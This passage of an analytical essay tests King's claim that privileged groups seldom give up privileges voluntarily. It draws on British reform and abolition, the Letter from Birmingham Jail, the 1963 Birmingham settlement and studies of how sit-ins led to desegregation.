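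Lizzeri and Persico think the growth of British cities made this bargain attractive. Cholera killed 32,000 people in 1831 and 1832, and life expectancy in the large provincial cities was 29 in the 1830s. Infection spread from poor districts to rich ones, so voters needed people without the vote to have clean water too. Local government's share of public spending rose from 17 per cent in 1790 to 41 per cent in 1890, and much of the increase went on sewers, filtered water and paved roads.

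Spending on the poor, in contrast, fell from 2 per cent of national income in 1820 to less than 1 per cent for most of the rest of the century. This fits poorly with the view that the elite was buying off a revolution. The political scientist Przeworski cites another study, of twelve European countries, that found no effect of wider voting rights on the size of government. But poor people can gain without receiving money from the state. After the 1867 reform, Parliament recognised trade unions and legalised strikes, which probably raised wages, as Lizzeri and Persico acknowledge. They also note that taxes became more progressive after 1870.

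They say their explanation complements the one based on the threat of revolution, and they do not claim that reform happened without pressure. Both could easily have been at work, with some members of Parliament supporting reform because they feared revolution and others because they wanted better drains.

A 2015 study by the economists Aidt and Franck provides more direct evidence of fear. They describe the threat theory as the view that elites share power only when threatened with political violence. They tested it on the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, in which farm labourers across southern England smashed threshing machines and burned haystacks. Constituencies close to the riots then elected more supporters of reform in 1831. Some voters may have sympathised with hungry labourers, but fear seems the likelier explanation for most.

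The history of the vote therefore provides little support for the claim that privileged groups never give up power voluntarily. Britain's elite was under pressure throughout, so nobody can be sure it would have refused to extend the vote otherwise. The history better supports the claim that elites yield when refusing would leave them worse off, since both theories describe an elite that did so. But much of the pressure involved violence or the threat of it, so this history is weak evidence that boycotts and strikes would have the same effect.

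### Who ended British slavery

Frederick Douglass said in 1857 that "power concedes nothing without a demand." He had escaped slavery in Maryland and become the most famous Black abolitionist in the United States. He was speaking at a celebration of Britain's emancipation of slaves in the West Indies. The occasion seems strange for that remark, because many people regard British abolition as the best example of a powerful country acting on its conscience.

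Britain's campaign against slavery is a good counterexample. Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807, when British ships carried more enslaved Africans than almost any other country's, and passed a law to end slavery in most of the empire in 1833. The navy spent decades chasing other countries' slave ships. In 1999 the political scientists Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape estimated that the campaign against the trade had cost Britain nearly 2 per cent of national income a year between 1807 and 1867, including losses to British commerce and to the sugar colonies. They estimated that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign.

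If this estimate is roughly right, Britain is a serious exception to the cost claim. No foreign power forced it to stop, and it lost money for sixty years. Eric Williams argued in 1944 that the sugar colonies were already in decline, so Britain was giving up something that no longer paid. But Seymour Drescher showed in 1977 that both the trade and the colonies were still valuable in 1807, and Kaufmann and Pape's figures fit his account better.

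The case is also hard to reconcile with Niebuhr's view of nations, though Kaufmann and Pape did not think Britain acted out of love for Africans. They argued that the most committed abolitionists were religious reformers who mainly wanted to cleanse their own society of sin. These reformers succeeded partly because the main parties were closely matched in Parliament and governments needed their votes. So persuasion created a bloc of committed abolitionists, which then put ordinary political pressure on ministers.

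The abolitionists had persuaded a great many people. In 1792 they sent Parliament 519 petitions with almost 400,000 signatures, and around the same time perhaps 300,000 people stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. In 1833 they collected well over a million signatures. Most of the signers had never been enslaved and stood to gain nothing personally. The signers could put pressure on politicians, especially after 1832, when more men gained the vote and many tiny boroughs lost their seats, which weakened the slave owners in the House of Commons.

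Enslaved people also applied pressure. Beginning in 1791, those in the French colony of Saint-Domingue overthrew slavery and founded Haiti, after defeating French, Spanish and British armies. Their revolt probably delayed British abolition at first, because opponents could say that talk of freedom led to massacres. The revolt in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which began as a strike, helped the cause more clearly. Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist deacon, planned for workers to stay away from the cane fields after Christmas until their owners agreed to pay them. Others set fire to plantations, and tens of thousands joined the rising. The rebels killed about fourteen white people. Soldiers and militia killed about two hundred rebels, and the courts had more than three hundred executed.

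White mobs then wrecked the missionaries' chapels, and the missionaries told the story in Britain, where they won over more petitioners. The revolt also gave ministers reason to think that keeping slavery would mean more revolts and more soldiers to put them down. Within two years, Parliament passed an act to abolish slavery. Douglass rightly gave the rebels some of the credit because they had shown the danger of keeping slavery, though nobody can say how long the petitioners would have needed without them.

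British slave owners did not give up slavery voluntarily. They fought abolition for almost fifty years, and when they lost, they received £20 million in compensation, about 40 per cent of the government's annual spending. The people they had enslaved received no compensation and had to keep working for them without pay for most of the week until 1838.

Whether the claim holds depends on the group. British taxpayers and sugar buyers accepted losses for the sake of other people, which Niebuhr would not have expected. But each of them had only a small stake in slavery, and the slave owners, who had the largest stake, had to be outvoted and compensated. King was talking about groups like the slave owners, and the evidence about them supports him. The exception is still important because it means that a public with less to lose can sometimes be persuaded to coerce a group that cannot be persuaded.

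### Whether "seldom" justifies pressure from the start

Of the three claims, "seldom" is the most believable, but it gives protesters a weaker justification for coercion than "never" would. Asking politely would be a waste of time if no privileged group ever gave way unless forced, but if some do, asking first might avoid a fight.

Whether protesters should first ask a privileged group to give up its privileges depends on how long an answer takes and who suffers in the meantime. Suppose that one request in twenty succeeds. Protesters should ask first if they will get an answer within a week, but the small chance of success may not be worth a five-year wait during which children attend inferior schools and the police beat people. The choice also depends on the method of protest, since starting a boycott early needs less justification than starting a blockade early.

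King did not rely on the general rule in Birmingham. He listed negotiation as the second of four steps in a nonviolent campaign, after collecting the facts and before the protesters prepared themselves and acted. Black leaders had already negotiated with the merchants, who broke their promises. This was better evidence about those merchants than any generalisation about privileged groups. In *MLK's manifesto*, the historian Robert Westbrook (2013) interprets the protests described in the *Letter* as an attempt to force new talks in good faith, not as an alternative to talking.

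A group that has never approached its target can't use King's answer. It might reasonably cite other people's failed talks with the same target, or promises the target has broken. If its only argument is that privileged groups seldom give up privileges voluntarily, it should at least ask first, unless delay would do serious harm.

A movement also has to decide whom to ask. Westbrook draws on the historian David Chappell, who described how King sorted white Southerners into three groups. A few sympathised with the movement, and the extreme segregationists were ready to fight it. A much larger group in between preferred segregation but would give it up rather than take personal risks to defend it. The movement could appeal to the conscience of the sympathisers and, at the same time, threaten the business and social peace of the people in the middle. Protesters therefore don't always have to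 finish persuading before they start applying pressure.

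## Tension, negotiation and lawbreaking in the Letter from Birmingham Jail

The eight clergymen wanted King to negotiate instead of marching. He replied in the *Letter* that he was marching to bring about negotiation. He listed four steps in any nonviolent campaign: collecting facts to find out whether there is an injustice, negotiation, self-purification and direct action. He said the movement had taken all four in Birmingham.

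### The four steps in Birmingham

King cited as facts that the courts treated Black residents with gross injustice and that Birmingham had more unsolved bombings of Black homes and churches than any other American city. He complained that the clergymen had deplored the demonstrations without showing similar concern about the conditions behind them. The bombings were useful evidence because people who distrusted King could check his claim against police records and newspapers.

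Negotiation had failed twice. King wrote that city officials had consistently refused to negotiate in good faith, and that the merchants had broken their September 1962 promise to take down their racial signs. The merchants had little reason to keep that promise once Shuttlesworth's organisation had stopped demonstrating. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor distrust the elite's promises of money for the same reason.

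Self-purification in Birmingham was largely training, though the term sounds religious. King described workshops on nonviolence in which volunteers repeatedly asked themselves whether they could take blows without hitting back and endure jail. Mantena (2023) notes in *Competing Theories of Nonviolent Politics* that nobody could join the protests without pledging to follow rules of conduct. King was following an established Gandhian procedure, for Mantena also points out that Shridharani's *War Without Violence* had set out similar stages in 1939, with negotiation and self-purification before direct action.

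Direct action meant sit-ins, marches and a boycott of the stores. King called the boycott a "by product" of the other actions, but he also said that the organisers had chosen the Easter shopping season as the best time "to bring pressure to bear on the merchants", which suggests that the boycott was part of the plan from the start. He may have worded this carefully because an Alabama grand jury had indicted him in 1956 under a law against boycotts.

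### Constructive tension

King wrote that nonviolent direct action tries to "create such a crisis and foster such a tension" that a community which has refused to negotiate must confront the issue. He knew the word "tension" would alarm his readers, so he distinguished the violent tension he had always opposed from a "constructive, nonviolent tension which is necessary for growth". His example was Socrates, who unsettled people with questions to free them from myths and half-truths.

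King's comparison with Socrates is only partly apt. An Athenian who was tired of Socrates could walk away without changing his opinions or losing any income. A Birmingham merchant facing the Easter boycott could also keep his opinions, but he would go on losing money until he changed his policy.

King also seems to contradict himself about the source of the tension. Later in the *Letter* he wrote that protesters "are not the creators of tension" and merely bring existing tension to the surface, as a doctor opens a boil. Both statements can be true if he used "tension" in two senses. The conflict between Black and white residents was much older than the marches, and so was the violence. The crisis was new, because until then white leaders had been able to ignore the conflict. Black residents had suffered nearly all the harm from segregation, and the campaign made merchants and officials bear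 some of it too.

This part of the *Letter* is the closest to Niebuhr, who had called the peace of his day an armistice between unequal powers and ranked equality above peace. King distinguished a "negative peace which is the absence of tension" from a positive peace, the presence of justice. He had almost concluded that white moderates, who cared more about order than justice, were a greater obstacle than the Ku Klux Klan. These moderates agreed with the movement's goals but objected to its methods and advised Black people to wait for a better time. Niebuhr himself had fitted much of that description in the 1950s.

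### Which laws a person may break

The clergymen had at least been consistent about the law, because they asked segregationists and protesters alike to rely on the courts. King admitted that his own position looked paradoxical, because he urged people to obey the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools while he broke other laws. He answered that people have a moral duty to obey just laws and to disobey unjust ones, and he offered several ways to tell them apart:

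- **Moral law:** a law is unjust if it conflicts with the moral law, as any law that degrades human personality does.
- **Equal application:** a law is unjust if a majority forces a minority to obey it but does not bind itself.
- **Voting:** a law is unjust if a majority inflicts it on a minority that had no part in making it because its members could not vote.
- **Enforcement:** a law can be just as written and unjust in the way officials apply it.

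The appeal to moral law comes from Augustine and Thomas Aquinas and belongs to the natural law tradition, which holds that human laws are subject to a moral standard that no legislature made. King argued that segregation fails to meet this standard because it gives one group a false sense of superiority and the other a false sense of inferiority.

Equal application is a weaker test of a law's justice than King's letter suggests. A defender of segregated buses could say that the law bound everyone, since white passengers could not sit in the Black section either. King would have had to reply that the burdens were unequal, which is an argument about degradation. Some fair laws also bind only a minority. Adults, for example, make children go to school but do not have to go themselves.

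King's voting test does not depend on theology, and anyone could apply it by looking at the electoral rolls. He pointed out that in some Alabama counties Black residents were the majority but not one was registered to vote. Niebuhr had argued that no tribunal is impartial when its own order is under threat, and Alabama's legislature had largely chosen its own electorate. But taken literally, the test condemns too many laws. The legislature that required segregation also outlawed murder, and King did not think Black Alabamians were free to commit it. He is more convincing if we take him to mean that people excluded from voting lose one important reason to obey a law they think wrong, which is that they had a fair chance to defeat it. They may still have other reasons to obey, such as the wrongness of killing in the case of murder.

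King applied the enforcement test to his own arrest for parading without a permit. He saw nothing wrong with requiring permits, but thought the ordinance became unjust when officials used it to preserve segregation and prevent peaceful protest. Often protesters can't break the law they object to. For example, a person whom Alabama kept off the electoral roll had no way to vote illegally in protest. The political philosopher John Rawls's definition of civil disobedience, reproduced in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, includes people who break traffic or trespass laws to protest against something else.

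### Why the lawbreaker should accept the penalty

King wrote that anyone who breaks an unjust law must do so "openly, lovingly, and with a willingness to ...". He wanted to distinguish the movement from segregationists who evaded or defied the courts, conduct he thought would lead to anarchy. He also expected people who went to jail willingly to arouse the conscience of the community, and he thought they were expressing "the highest respect for law". In practice, the rule also makes people less likely to break laws frivolously, because they expect to go to jail for it.

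But accepting the penalty does not show that the cause is just. A segregationist who openly defied a federal court and went quietly to jail would have met the condition. The case against him is that the ruling he defied degraded nobody and that he could vote for the politicians who appoint and confirm federal judges.

King did not think that people who break unjust laws must always do so openly and accept the punishment. He wrote that in Hitler's Germany he would have helped Jews although it was illegal, and hiding a Jewish family required secrecy. The rule makes sense where protesters can bear the penalties and the public might be moved. Aitchison (2018), in *Domination and Disobedience*, also argues that requiring openness and acceptance of punishment is too demanding for some protesters. An undocumented migrant who breaks the law publicly, for instance, risks deportation.

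Natural law let King say that a segregation law had no claim to obedience even if the campaign against it failed. Niebuhr could not argue this way, because he thought nothing was wrong in itself except ill will, so he had to justify resistance by its probable results. King's approach has an advantage when results are hard to predict, as Niebuhr's own bad advice in the 1950s suggests they were. Its weakness is that segregationists also believed that God was on their side, and an appeal to a higher law does not settle who has understood it correctly. King's argument about voting is better suited to readers who don't share his faith.

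Natural law also leaves a large part of the campaign unexplained. It justifies a protester's sitting at a forbidden lunch counter, but it does not explain why the owner would ever serve him. King relied on pressure for that, and his argument was much the same as Niebuhr's.

### Persuasion or coercion

Rawls thought civil disobedience addresses the majority's sense of justice. It "may warn and admonish", he wrote, but "it is not itself a threat". In a footnote to *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he presented his account as a wider framework for the kind of view King had taken in the *Letter*. Livingston's *Power for the Powerless* traces how Rawls and other liberal scholars arrived at this reading in the 1960s. They sympathised with the civil rights movement but doubted that an appeal to divine law could justify disobedience in a secular state, so they recast the movement's disobedience as an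 appeal to the Constitution.

Several passages support Rawls's view that civil disobedience appeals to the majority's sense of justice. King wrote that protesters would "present our very bodies" to lay their case before the conscience of the local and national community. He compared the protesters to Socrates and wanted to expose injustice to "the air of national opinion". He also addressed the clergymen courteously, as men of good will whom he might convince.

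Rawls, however, was describing a "nearly just" society, and King asked whether anyone could call Alabama's legislature democratically elected. A defender of Rawls can reply that the relevant majority was the national one, whose Constitution already promised equal protection and only had to be enforced. That fairly describes part of King's strategy, but not his pressure on Birmingham's merchants, whose sense of justice had not been enough to keep the segregation signs down.

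Other passages support a coercive reading. King timed the campaign to hurt sales, and he wanted a situation "so crisis packed that it will inevitably open the door to negotiation". He said the new mayor would not give up resistance to desegregation without pressure, and right after that came his sentence about privileged groups, which refers to Niebuhr. In *A Stone of Hope*, Chappell argues that the movement's Black leaders shared the biblical prophets' low opinion of human nature and so did not expect white Southerners to reform without a fight.

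Aitchison, a political theorist writing about protest in general, defines coercion broadly enough to include these methods. To coerce someone, in his account, is to interfere with their choices to make them do what they otherwise would not, for example by imposing a burden that significantly affects their interests. Mere annoyance does not count, so he suggests that blocking a road for an hour is only an inconvenience, while blocking it for a week is plausibly coercive. By this standard, a boycott that lasted through the Easter season was coercive, though one march through Birmingham was not.

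Aitchison also argues that such coercion can be legitimate in a broadly democratic society when people whom the state governs harshly and excludes from its decisions use it as a substitute for the political rights they lack. Black Alabamians were in this position, unlike a minority that loses one vote but may win the next. King's complaint about the electoral rolls fits this argument closely, and better than it fits Rawls's.

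The philosophers Kimberley Brownlee, William Smith and Daniel Markovits take a position between those of Rawls and Aitchison. They would let protesters use limited coercion to get a neglected issue discussed, but not to dictate the decision. King's stated purpose for direct action, to force a community to negotiate, sounds similar. But the merchants had already negotiated in September, and the movement needed an agreement they would keep. A boycott that ends only when the merchants accept terms pressures them to accept those terms as well as to talk.

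Historians disagree about whether King always thought this way. David Garrow argued that King relied on persuading white Southerners until his campaign in Albany, Georgia, failed in 1962, and then turned to coercion. Fairclough (1986), in *Martin Luther King, Jr. and the Quest for Nonviolent Social Change*, finds little evidence of such a shift. He quotes King in 1957 describing a nonviolent mass movement as "power under discipline", and thinks King had known for years that he needed pressure and learned in Birmingham how to make it effective. Livingston sees King as more ambivalent, hesitating to admit the coercive side of his campaigns through Birmingham and accepting it openly only in his last years. In 1966, King held up a 43-day strike by some 35,000 airline machinists as a model of power, and the next year he wrote that ethical appeals needed the support of "some form of constructive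 coercive power".

Fairclough and Livingston disagree partly because they are describing different things. Fairclough mainly describes what King did, and King's campaigns had put pressure on businesses since Montgomery. Livingston describes what King was willing to say about that pressure, which changed over time. In the *Letter*, which comes in the middle of that change, King used the word "pressure" freely but did not call it coercion. Even that much candour is notable, given Fairclough's warning that King aimed many of his public statements at white audiences.

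Mantena thinks that framing the issue as a choice between persuasion and coercion misses what was distinctive about King and Gandhi. She argues that both believed people defend their prejudices with pride and fear as well as reasons, so argument alone rarely moves them and disruption alone makes them angrier. Their solution was discipline. To explain why it works, she draws on Niebuhr's account of how suffering without retaliation calms opponents and wins over bystanders. On this reading, the workshops and pledges of the third step made the disruption of the fourth persuasive.

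Discipline also left opponents room to settle. *Theoretical Foundations of Satyagraha* (Mantena, 2017) describes how protesters in Gandhi's campaigns declared specific demands and left the other side ways to give in without losing face. King's insistence that he wanted to negotiate served the same purpose.

Mantena's account explains the effect of discipline on onlookers well, but it explains less about the merchants, who lost the same sales whether the boycotters were disciplined or furious. She allows that direct action may always work through the compelling force of numbers, and says that King and Gandhi wanted to soften the appearance of brute coercion because it would lose them support. Softening the appearance of coercion does not remove it. On the most accurate reading of the *Letter*, King meant to coerce Birmingham's merchants and officials and to persuade the rest of the country,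 and discipline mattered mainly for persuasion.

King's passage on black nationalism fits neither category neatly. He warned that if white people rejected nonviolent leaders, millions of Black Americans would turn to black nationalism, which would lead to "a frightening racial nightmare". Rawls would permit a warning, and the passage was not a threat by Nozick's conditions, because King was not proposing to bring the nightmare about. But Fairclough believes that King deliberately exploited white fear of Black violence even though he deplored the violence. If so, his nonviolent movement gained some of its power from the possibility that others would be violent.

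### The charge that King provoked violence

The clergymen objected that even peaceful demonstrations could incite violence. King answered that this was like condemning a robbery victim for carrying money, or Jesus for provoking the crucifixion. Society, he wrote, "must protect the robbed and punish the robber".

King was right about blame, because a policeman who beats a peaceful marcher is responsible for the beating. If the threat of violence were enough to stop a protest, violent people could veto any protest they disliked. But the robbed man in King's analogy did not hope to be robbed, whereas peaceful protesters benefit from their opponents' violence, which the historian James Colaiaco has described as the "paradox" of nonviolent direct action. Bayard Rustin, who had advised King since Montgomery, said that protest becomes effective to the degree that it draws brutality from those in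 power.

Fairclough shows that the organisers understood this. In Albany, the police chief, Laurie Pritchett, had trained his officers to arrest demonstrators courteously and found jail space for them in nearby counties. Thousands of protesters went to jail, but the city still refused to negotiate and Washington did almost nothing. For the next campaign, King's organisation chose Birmingham, where the police commissioner, "Bull" Connor, had a record of brutality. Shuttlesworth later said that "the idea of facing 'Bull' Connor was the thing". In the *Letter*, King emphasised that he had delayed the protests until after the mayoral election and had hoped to see Connor defeated. Both accounts can be true, since Connor still controlled the police after he lost.

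A closer analogy would be a man who suspects that the police are protecting a gang of robbers and walks through its territory with a wallet in his hand and a photographer behind him. He has not caused the robbery, and he may be the only person who can prove it happens. King likewise wrote in notes from 1965 that people who bear witness to an evil do not cause it.

It is harder to say what the organisers owed the people they put at risk. Fairclough accepts that their tactics were manipulative, but says they did not hide the dangers from their followers and that staff members faced the same dangers. They also tried to attract violence that was dramatic but not deadly, partly by making sure reporters were present. By his count, police attacks killed two people in all of the organisation's Southern demonstrations. This defence is reasonable for adults who had been through the workshops, but weaker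 for the schoolchildren who marched in May, because children are less able to judge such a risk.

### The charge that King weakened respect for law

Critics such as the political scientist Herbert Storing, in *The Case Against Civil Disobedience* (1969), thought that the practice undermined respect for law. Part of the worry is that people may imitate King's lawbreaking without the conditions he attached to it, remembering only that a great man broke laws he thought unjust. People do remember his example, since civil disobedience owes its present prestige largely to the civil rights movement, as an essay from the Heritage Foundation observes.

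King's best reply is that Alabama's officials had already done much to weaken respect for law. They resisted federal rulings, kept citizens from voting and left bombings unsolved. He wrote that law and order exist to establish justice, and that when they fail, they become dams that block social progress. People whom the law has never protected are unlikely to learn contempt for it from watching King go to jail.

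The objection has more force against the Good Friday march, because King was defying a court as well as an ordinance. In his discussion of unjust laws, he mentioned the permit rule but not the injunction. In 1967 the Supreme Court upheld his contempt conviction by five votes to four, because the marchers had not asked the courts to lift the injunction before disobeying it. The majority wrote that no man can be judge in his own case, "however righteous his motives", and called respect for judicial process "a small price to pay for the civilizing hand of law".

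The injunction arrived just before Easter in April 1963, and obeying it during a legal challenge would probably have meant missing the shopping season on which the campaign depended. In 1969, almost six years after the march, the Supreme Court threw out Shuttlesworth's conviction for parading in it without a permit, because the ordinance gave officials too much power to refuse permits.

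## What made Birmingham's businesses yield, and what later studies of protest found

King's Good Friday march put him in jail and led to the *Letter*, but it did not make Birmingham's merchants yield. They settled four weeks later, by which time police had arrested some 2,400 people. Historians still disagree about which kind of pressure led them to settle.

### From the first sit-ins to the agreement

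The campaign opened on 3 April 1963 with lunch-counter sit-ins and a boycott of downtown stores. According to Bhamwiki's *Birmingham Campaign*, the leaders wanted Black residents to stop shopping downtown for six weeks, and organisers walked around the district to check that people were staying away from segregated stores. Among other demands, the leaders wanted the city government to hire Black employees on merit and to reopen its closed parks and swimming pools on an integrated basis.

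Few adults would volunteer for arrest, which could get them fired. King had learned in Albany, Fairclough writes, that at most 5 per cent of a Black community would go to jail, so in Birmingham his staff turned to schoolchildren. On 2 May more than a thousand of them left their classes to march, and police arrested hundreds. The next day Connor used dogs and fire hoses on the marchers, and people around the world saw the pictures.

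White businessmen were still resisting desegregation. The New Republic's *Celebrating Dr. King's Birthday* describes a group of them rejecting a federal mediator's proposals, then going outside and finding what King called "a veritable sea of Negro faces" in the streets and store aisles. Within three days they had agreed to desegregate. Their chief negotiator was Sidney Smyer, a property developer whom Garrow (2001) describes in *Many Birminghams* as a former extreme segregationist.

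The two sides announced their agreement on 10 May. Barnett Wright reproduces King's statement of the first term below, and The 60s at 50 (2013), a blog that collects newspaper reports from the period, gives the others:

- The downtown stores would desegregate their lunch counters, restrooms, fitting rooms and drinking fountains in stages within 90 days.
- Stores and industries would hire and promote Black workers without discrimination, and would take on Black clerks and sales staff within 60 days.
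- Jailed demonstrators would go free on bond or on a promise to appear in court.
- A committee of Black and white members would start work within two weeks.

In return, the movement would end the boycott and the demonstrations. A dispatch of 9 May, in Real Time 1960s' *Full agreement reached in Birmingham*, reported that Black negotiators had scaled down their demands and accepted promises in place of immediate action. This was more accurate than one newspaper's headline, "Negro Victory: All Terms Met". The reported terms left out the parks and the city jobs, probably because merchants had no power to grant them. The merchants also could not drop the charges against the demonstrators, so they promised only to recommend that the city do so.

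King again relied on promises from merchants who had broken their word eight months earlier. This time the promises had deadlines, and the merchants had seen what would happen if they missed them. On 11 May bombs hit the home of King's brother and the motel used as the campaign's headquarters. Black residents rioted that night, but the agreement survived, and stores began to desegregate that summer.

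### Three explanations

The sociologist Aldon Morris argued in 1993 that the movement won in Birmingham itself, by making it impossible to do business downtown. On this view, the boycott and the mass marches mattered more than Connor's brutality or Washington's mediators. The historian Kevin Young (2024) also thinks the wider movement won because it directly hurt white business owners. His article, *Black economic boycotts of the civil rights era still offer lessons* (ArcaMax), quotes Smyer saying in May 1963, "I'm still a segregationist." In Sharp's terms this was accommodation, since Smyer gave in without changing his mind.

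The timing suggests that lost sales alone were not enough. Easter fell on 14 April, and three weeks later the businessmen were still refusing the mediator's proposals. They gave way only after crowds filled the business district. Fairclough quotes the historian Robert Corley, who concluded that King's demonstrators had "threatened chaos in a city whose leaders were now desperate for order". A. G. Gaston, a wealthy Black businessman who at first opposed the protests, said afterwards that the demonstrations had given Black negotiators a wedge they had never had before.

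Garrow put more weight on opinion outside the South. In his 1978 book on the Selma campaign, he argued that by 1963 King was using confrontations with violent segregationists to win over the North and force the federal government to act. Outside opinion had certainly affected Smyer. Wright reports that Smyer was at a Rotary convention in Tokyo in 1961 when a Japanese newspaper printed a picture of a mob in Birmingham beating Freedom Riders, who were testing segregation on interstate buses. But despite the embarrassment, the stores stayed segregated for the next two years.

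Glenn Eskew, in *But for Birmingham* (1997), explains the businesses' concessions partly by a division among the city's white leaders. Segregation had long helped the iron and steel companies keep wages low, and they sold their products elsewhere. Retailers, bankers and property developers needed a busy downtown and a city that outsiders would invest in. Some of them had already backed the change of government that removed Connor.

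A comparison with Albany supports Eskew on this point. *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success* (Biggs and Andrews 2015) reports that the boycott there badly hurt white merchants, as their letters to the police chief showed, but the city commission blocked their attempts to concede. Birmingham's officials were less able to block concessions. Connor and his fellow commissioners were disputing the new mayor's right to take office, so in early May the city had two rival governments. Businessmen could make a private bargain while the politicians were in court.

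Eskew was also highly critical of the bargain. Publishers Weekly's review of his book *But for Birmingham* quotes his view that King "accommodated empty biracial negotiations that granted him prestige". Eskew thought the settlement gave local authority to prosperous Black residents who had opposed the protests from the start. He had reason to complain about who gained influence, but "empty" is too harsh for talks that produced desegregated lunch counters. The word better describes the talks of September 1962.

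### When a target gives in

Joseph Luders, a political scientist, offered a more general explanation in a 2006 article and a 2010 book. In his model, a target yields when its disruption cost (what it loses by holding out) exceeds its concession cost (what it loses by giving in). In the book's chapter on individual cities, published online as Luders (2012), *Local Struggles*, he adds that targets must also anticipate what third parties will do. A store owner facing a boycott by Black customers may be just as afraid that white customers will boycott the store if it integrates.

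Luders used the two costs to sort targets into four types:

- **Accommodators** face a high disruption cost and a low concession cost, so they settle.
- **Resisters** face a low disruption cost and a high concession cost, so they hold out.
- **Vacillators** face high costs either way, and tend to stall or change course.
- **Conformers** face low costs either way, and do what others around them do.

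In an example with invented figures, a downtown department store sells $400,000 worth of goods a month, a quarter of it to Black customers, and keeps 30 cents of each dollar after paying for the goods. A boycott cuts its monthly sales to Black customers by $80,000, and the marches scare off white shoppers who would have spent $30,000. The store's disruption cost is 30 per cent of the $110,000 in lost sales, or $33,000 a month.

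Suppose the owner considers integrating his lunch counter while the other stores stay segregated. He expects white customers who spend $120,000 a month to leave for his rivals, which would cost him $36,000 a month, so he holds out. If all the stores integrate on the same day, white customers who object have no segregated store to switch to. He then expects to lose only $15,000 a month in sales to them, which would cost him $4,500 a month, so he settles.

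Biggs and Andrews report that real store managers faced this problem in Austin, Texas, where the managers of two national chains, Woolworth's and Kress, refused to desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them. Six stores in Nashville solved it in 1960 by desegregating their lunch counters at the same time, without telling the press beforehand. Protesters therefore have a reason to target competing businesses together, even if one of them looks like an easier opponent.

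A hypothetical manufacturer sells $2 million worth of iron pipe a month to builders in other states. It has hardly any Black customers, so the boycott costs it almost nothing, and marches that delay its deliveries cost it about $1,000 a month. The protesters want it to open its skilled jobs to Black workers. Its managers see a one-in-four chance that white workers would respond with a strike costing $240,000 over the year, an expected cost of $5,000 a month. Because this is more than the protests cost, the managers will hold out however faithfully Black residents boycott the downtown stores. Their calculation would change if their own Black workers went on strike or if builders stopped buying the pipe.

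King's 1964 campaign in St. Augustine, Florida, shows why a target vulnerable to economic pressure may still refuse to yield. The city depended on tourism, so demonstrations could seriously damage its economy. But the Ku Klux Klan was strong there and had close ties to the police, so businesses that integrated had reason to fear reprisals. In Fairclough's account, the protests were largely ineffective, and the city's hotels and restaurants desegregated only under the Civil Rights Act and lawsuits enforcing it.

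To test the model, researchers have to estimate the costs without looking at who gave in, and allow for targets misjudging those costs. Many white leaders at first underestimated what refusing the protesters' demands would cost them because they expected the sit-ins of 1960 to fizzle out, but by that May one store manager saw no sign of an end.

### Sit-ins and desegregation in 334 cities

Biggs and Andrews came closer to a proper test by including cities where nobody protested. They studied 334 towns and cities in fourteen Southern and border states, each with at least 10,000 people and 1,000 non-white residents. Students held sit-ins in 66 of them between 1 February and 14 April 1960. By the end of 1961, 90 of the 334 had desegregated lunch counters, according to lists kept by the Congress of Racial Equality.

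Biggs and Andrews stopped counting sit-ins before the first city, Nashville, desegregated on 11 May 1960, so desegregation could not have caused the protests they measured. But something else might have caused both. For instance, students may have protested where segregation was already weak. Biggs and Andrews therefore adjusted for the strength of local movement organisations, white support for segregationist politicians, Black incomes and more than a dozen other characteristics.

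After these adjustments, a sit-in multiplied the odds of desegregation by the end of 1960 by about five. Because odds differ from probabilities, a city with a 10 per cent chance of desegregating without a sit-in would have a chance of about 36 per cent with one. The estimate was similar for the end of 1961, and rose to nearly seven with a different organisation's list of desegregated cities. Comparing cities only with others in the same state made little difference. Leaving out a measure of Black workers' occupations cut the estimate to 2.8, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

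Black purchasing power also made a large difference. Raising a Black community's total annual income from $4 million to $22 million raised the odds of desegregation by the end of 1961 almost fivefold. There is no obvious reason why a store owner's conscience would depend on how much money his Black neighbours have to spend, so this finding supports Niebuhr's account of boycotts as pressure over King's 1958 claim that they were merely a means of awakening moral shame.

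The presence of an organised white opposition group, such as a White Citizens' Council, cut the odds of desegregation by about five-sixths in 1960, as Luders would expect if merchants feared retaliation. The evidence was weaker for his claim that some industries are more vulnerable than others. The share of workers in shops and restaurants had a clear effect with only one of the two lists, and Biggs and Andrews thought that effect implausibly large.

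The study also bears on King's statement that privileged groups seldom give up their privileges voluntarily. Since only 66 cities had sit-ins before Easter 1960, at least 24 of the 90 that desegregated had not had one by then. Some of them may have had protests later. Others probably acted to avoid protests, since sit-ins in nearby cities also made desegregation more likely. Orlando, for example, desegregated after very little protest of its own. Merchants who integrated because they had seen what happened to merchants in nearby cities acted before anyone forced them, but hardly out of generosity.

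Garrow's claim that resistance to desegregating public facilities was virtually region-wide until Congress acted in 1964 is too sweeping for the upper South. Two-thirds of the Virginia cities in the sample had desegregated lunch counters by the end of 1961, and in May 1963 the Justice Department counted 204 cities with at least one desegregated lunch counter. But none of the sampled cities in four Deep South states had desegregated lunch counters by the end of 1961, and it is generous to count a city as desegregated on the basis of one lunch counter.

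Biggs and Andrews did not assign sit-ins at random, so some unmeasured difference between the cities could still explain part of the result. They also limit their conclusion to protests that targeted businesses partly dependent on Black customers and that came in a wave spreading quickly across the region. Protests should achieve less when few people see them and the target does not need the protesters or their supporters.

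Studies of other protests have produced weaker or mixed results. Biggs and Andrews cite Doug McAdam and Yang Su's finding that large, disruptive demonstrations against the Vietnam War drew more attention to the issue in Congress but reduced voting for peace measures. Brayden King and Sarah Soule found that protests against companies lowered their stock returns over a period of weeks. A fall in share price is a disruption cost, but it does not show that the company conceded anything.

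### How Washington and white voters reacted

Andrews and Gaby (2015) point out in *Local Protest and Federal Policy* that protesters usually targeted local businesses, so their effect on federal policy was indirect. But the protests spread. Morris (1999), in *Retrospective on Civil Rights Movement*, cites a count of 758 demonstrations in 186 Southern cities in the ten weeks after Birmingham, with at least 14,733 arrests. President Kennedy proposed a civil rights bill in June. According to ArcaMax, he acknowledged that the protests had "made the executive branch act faster".

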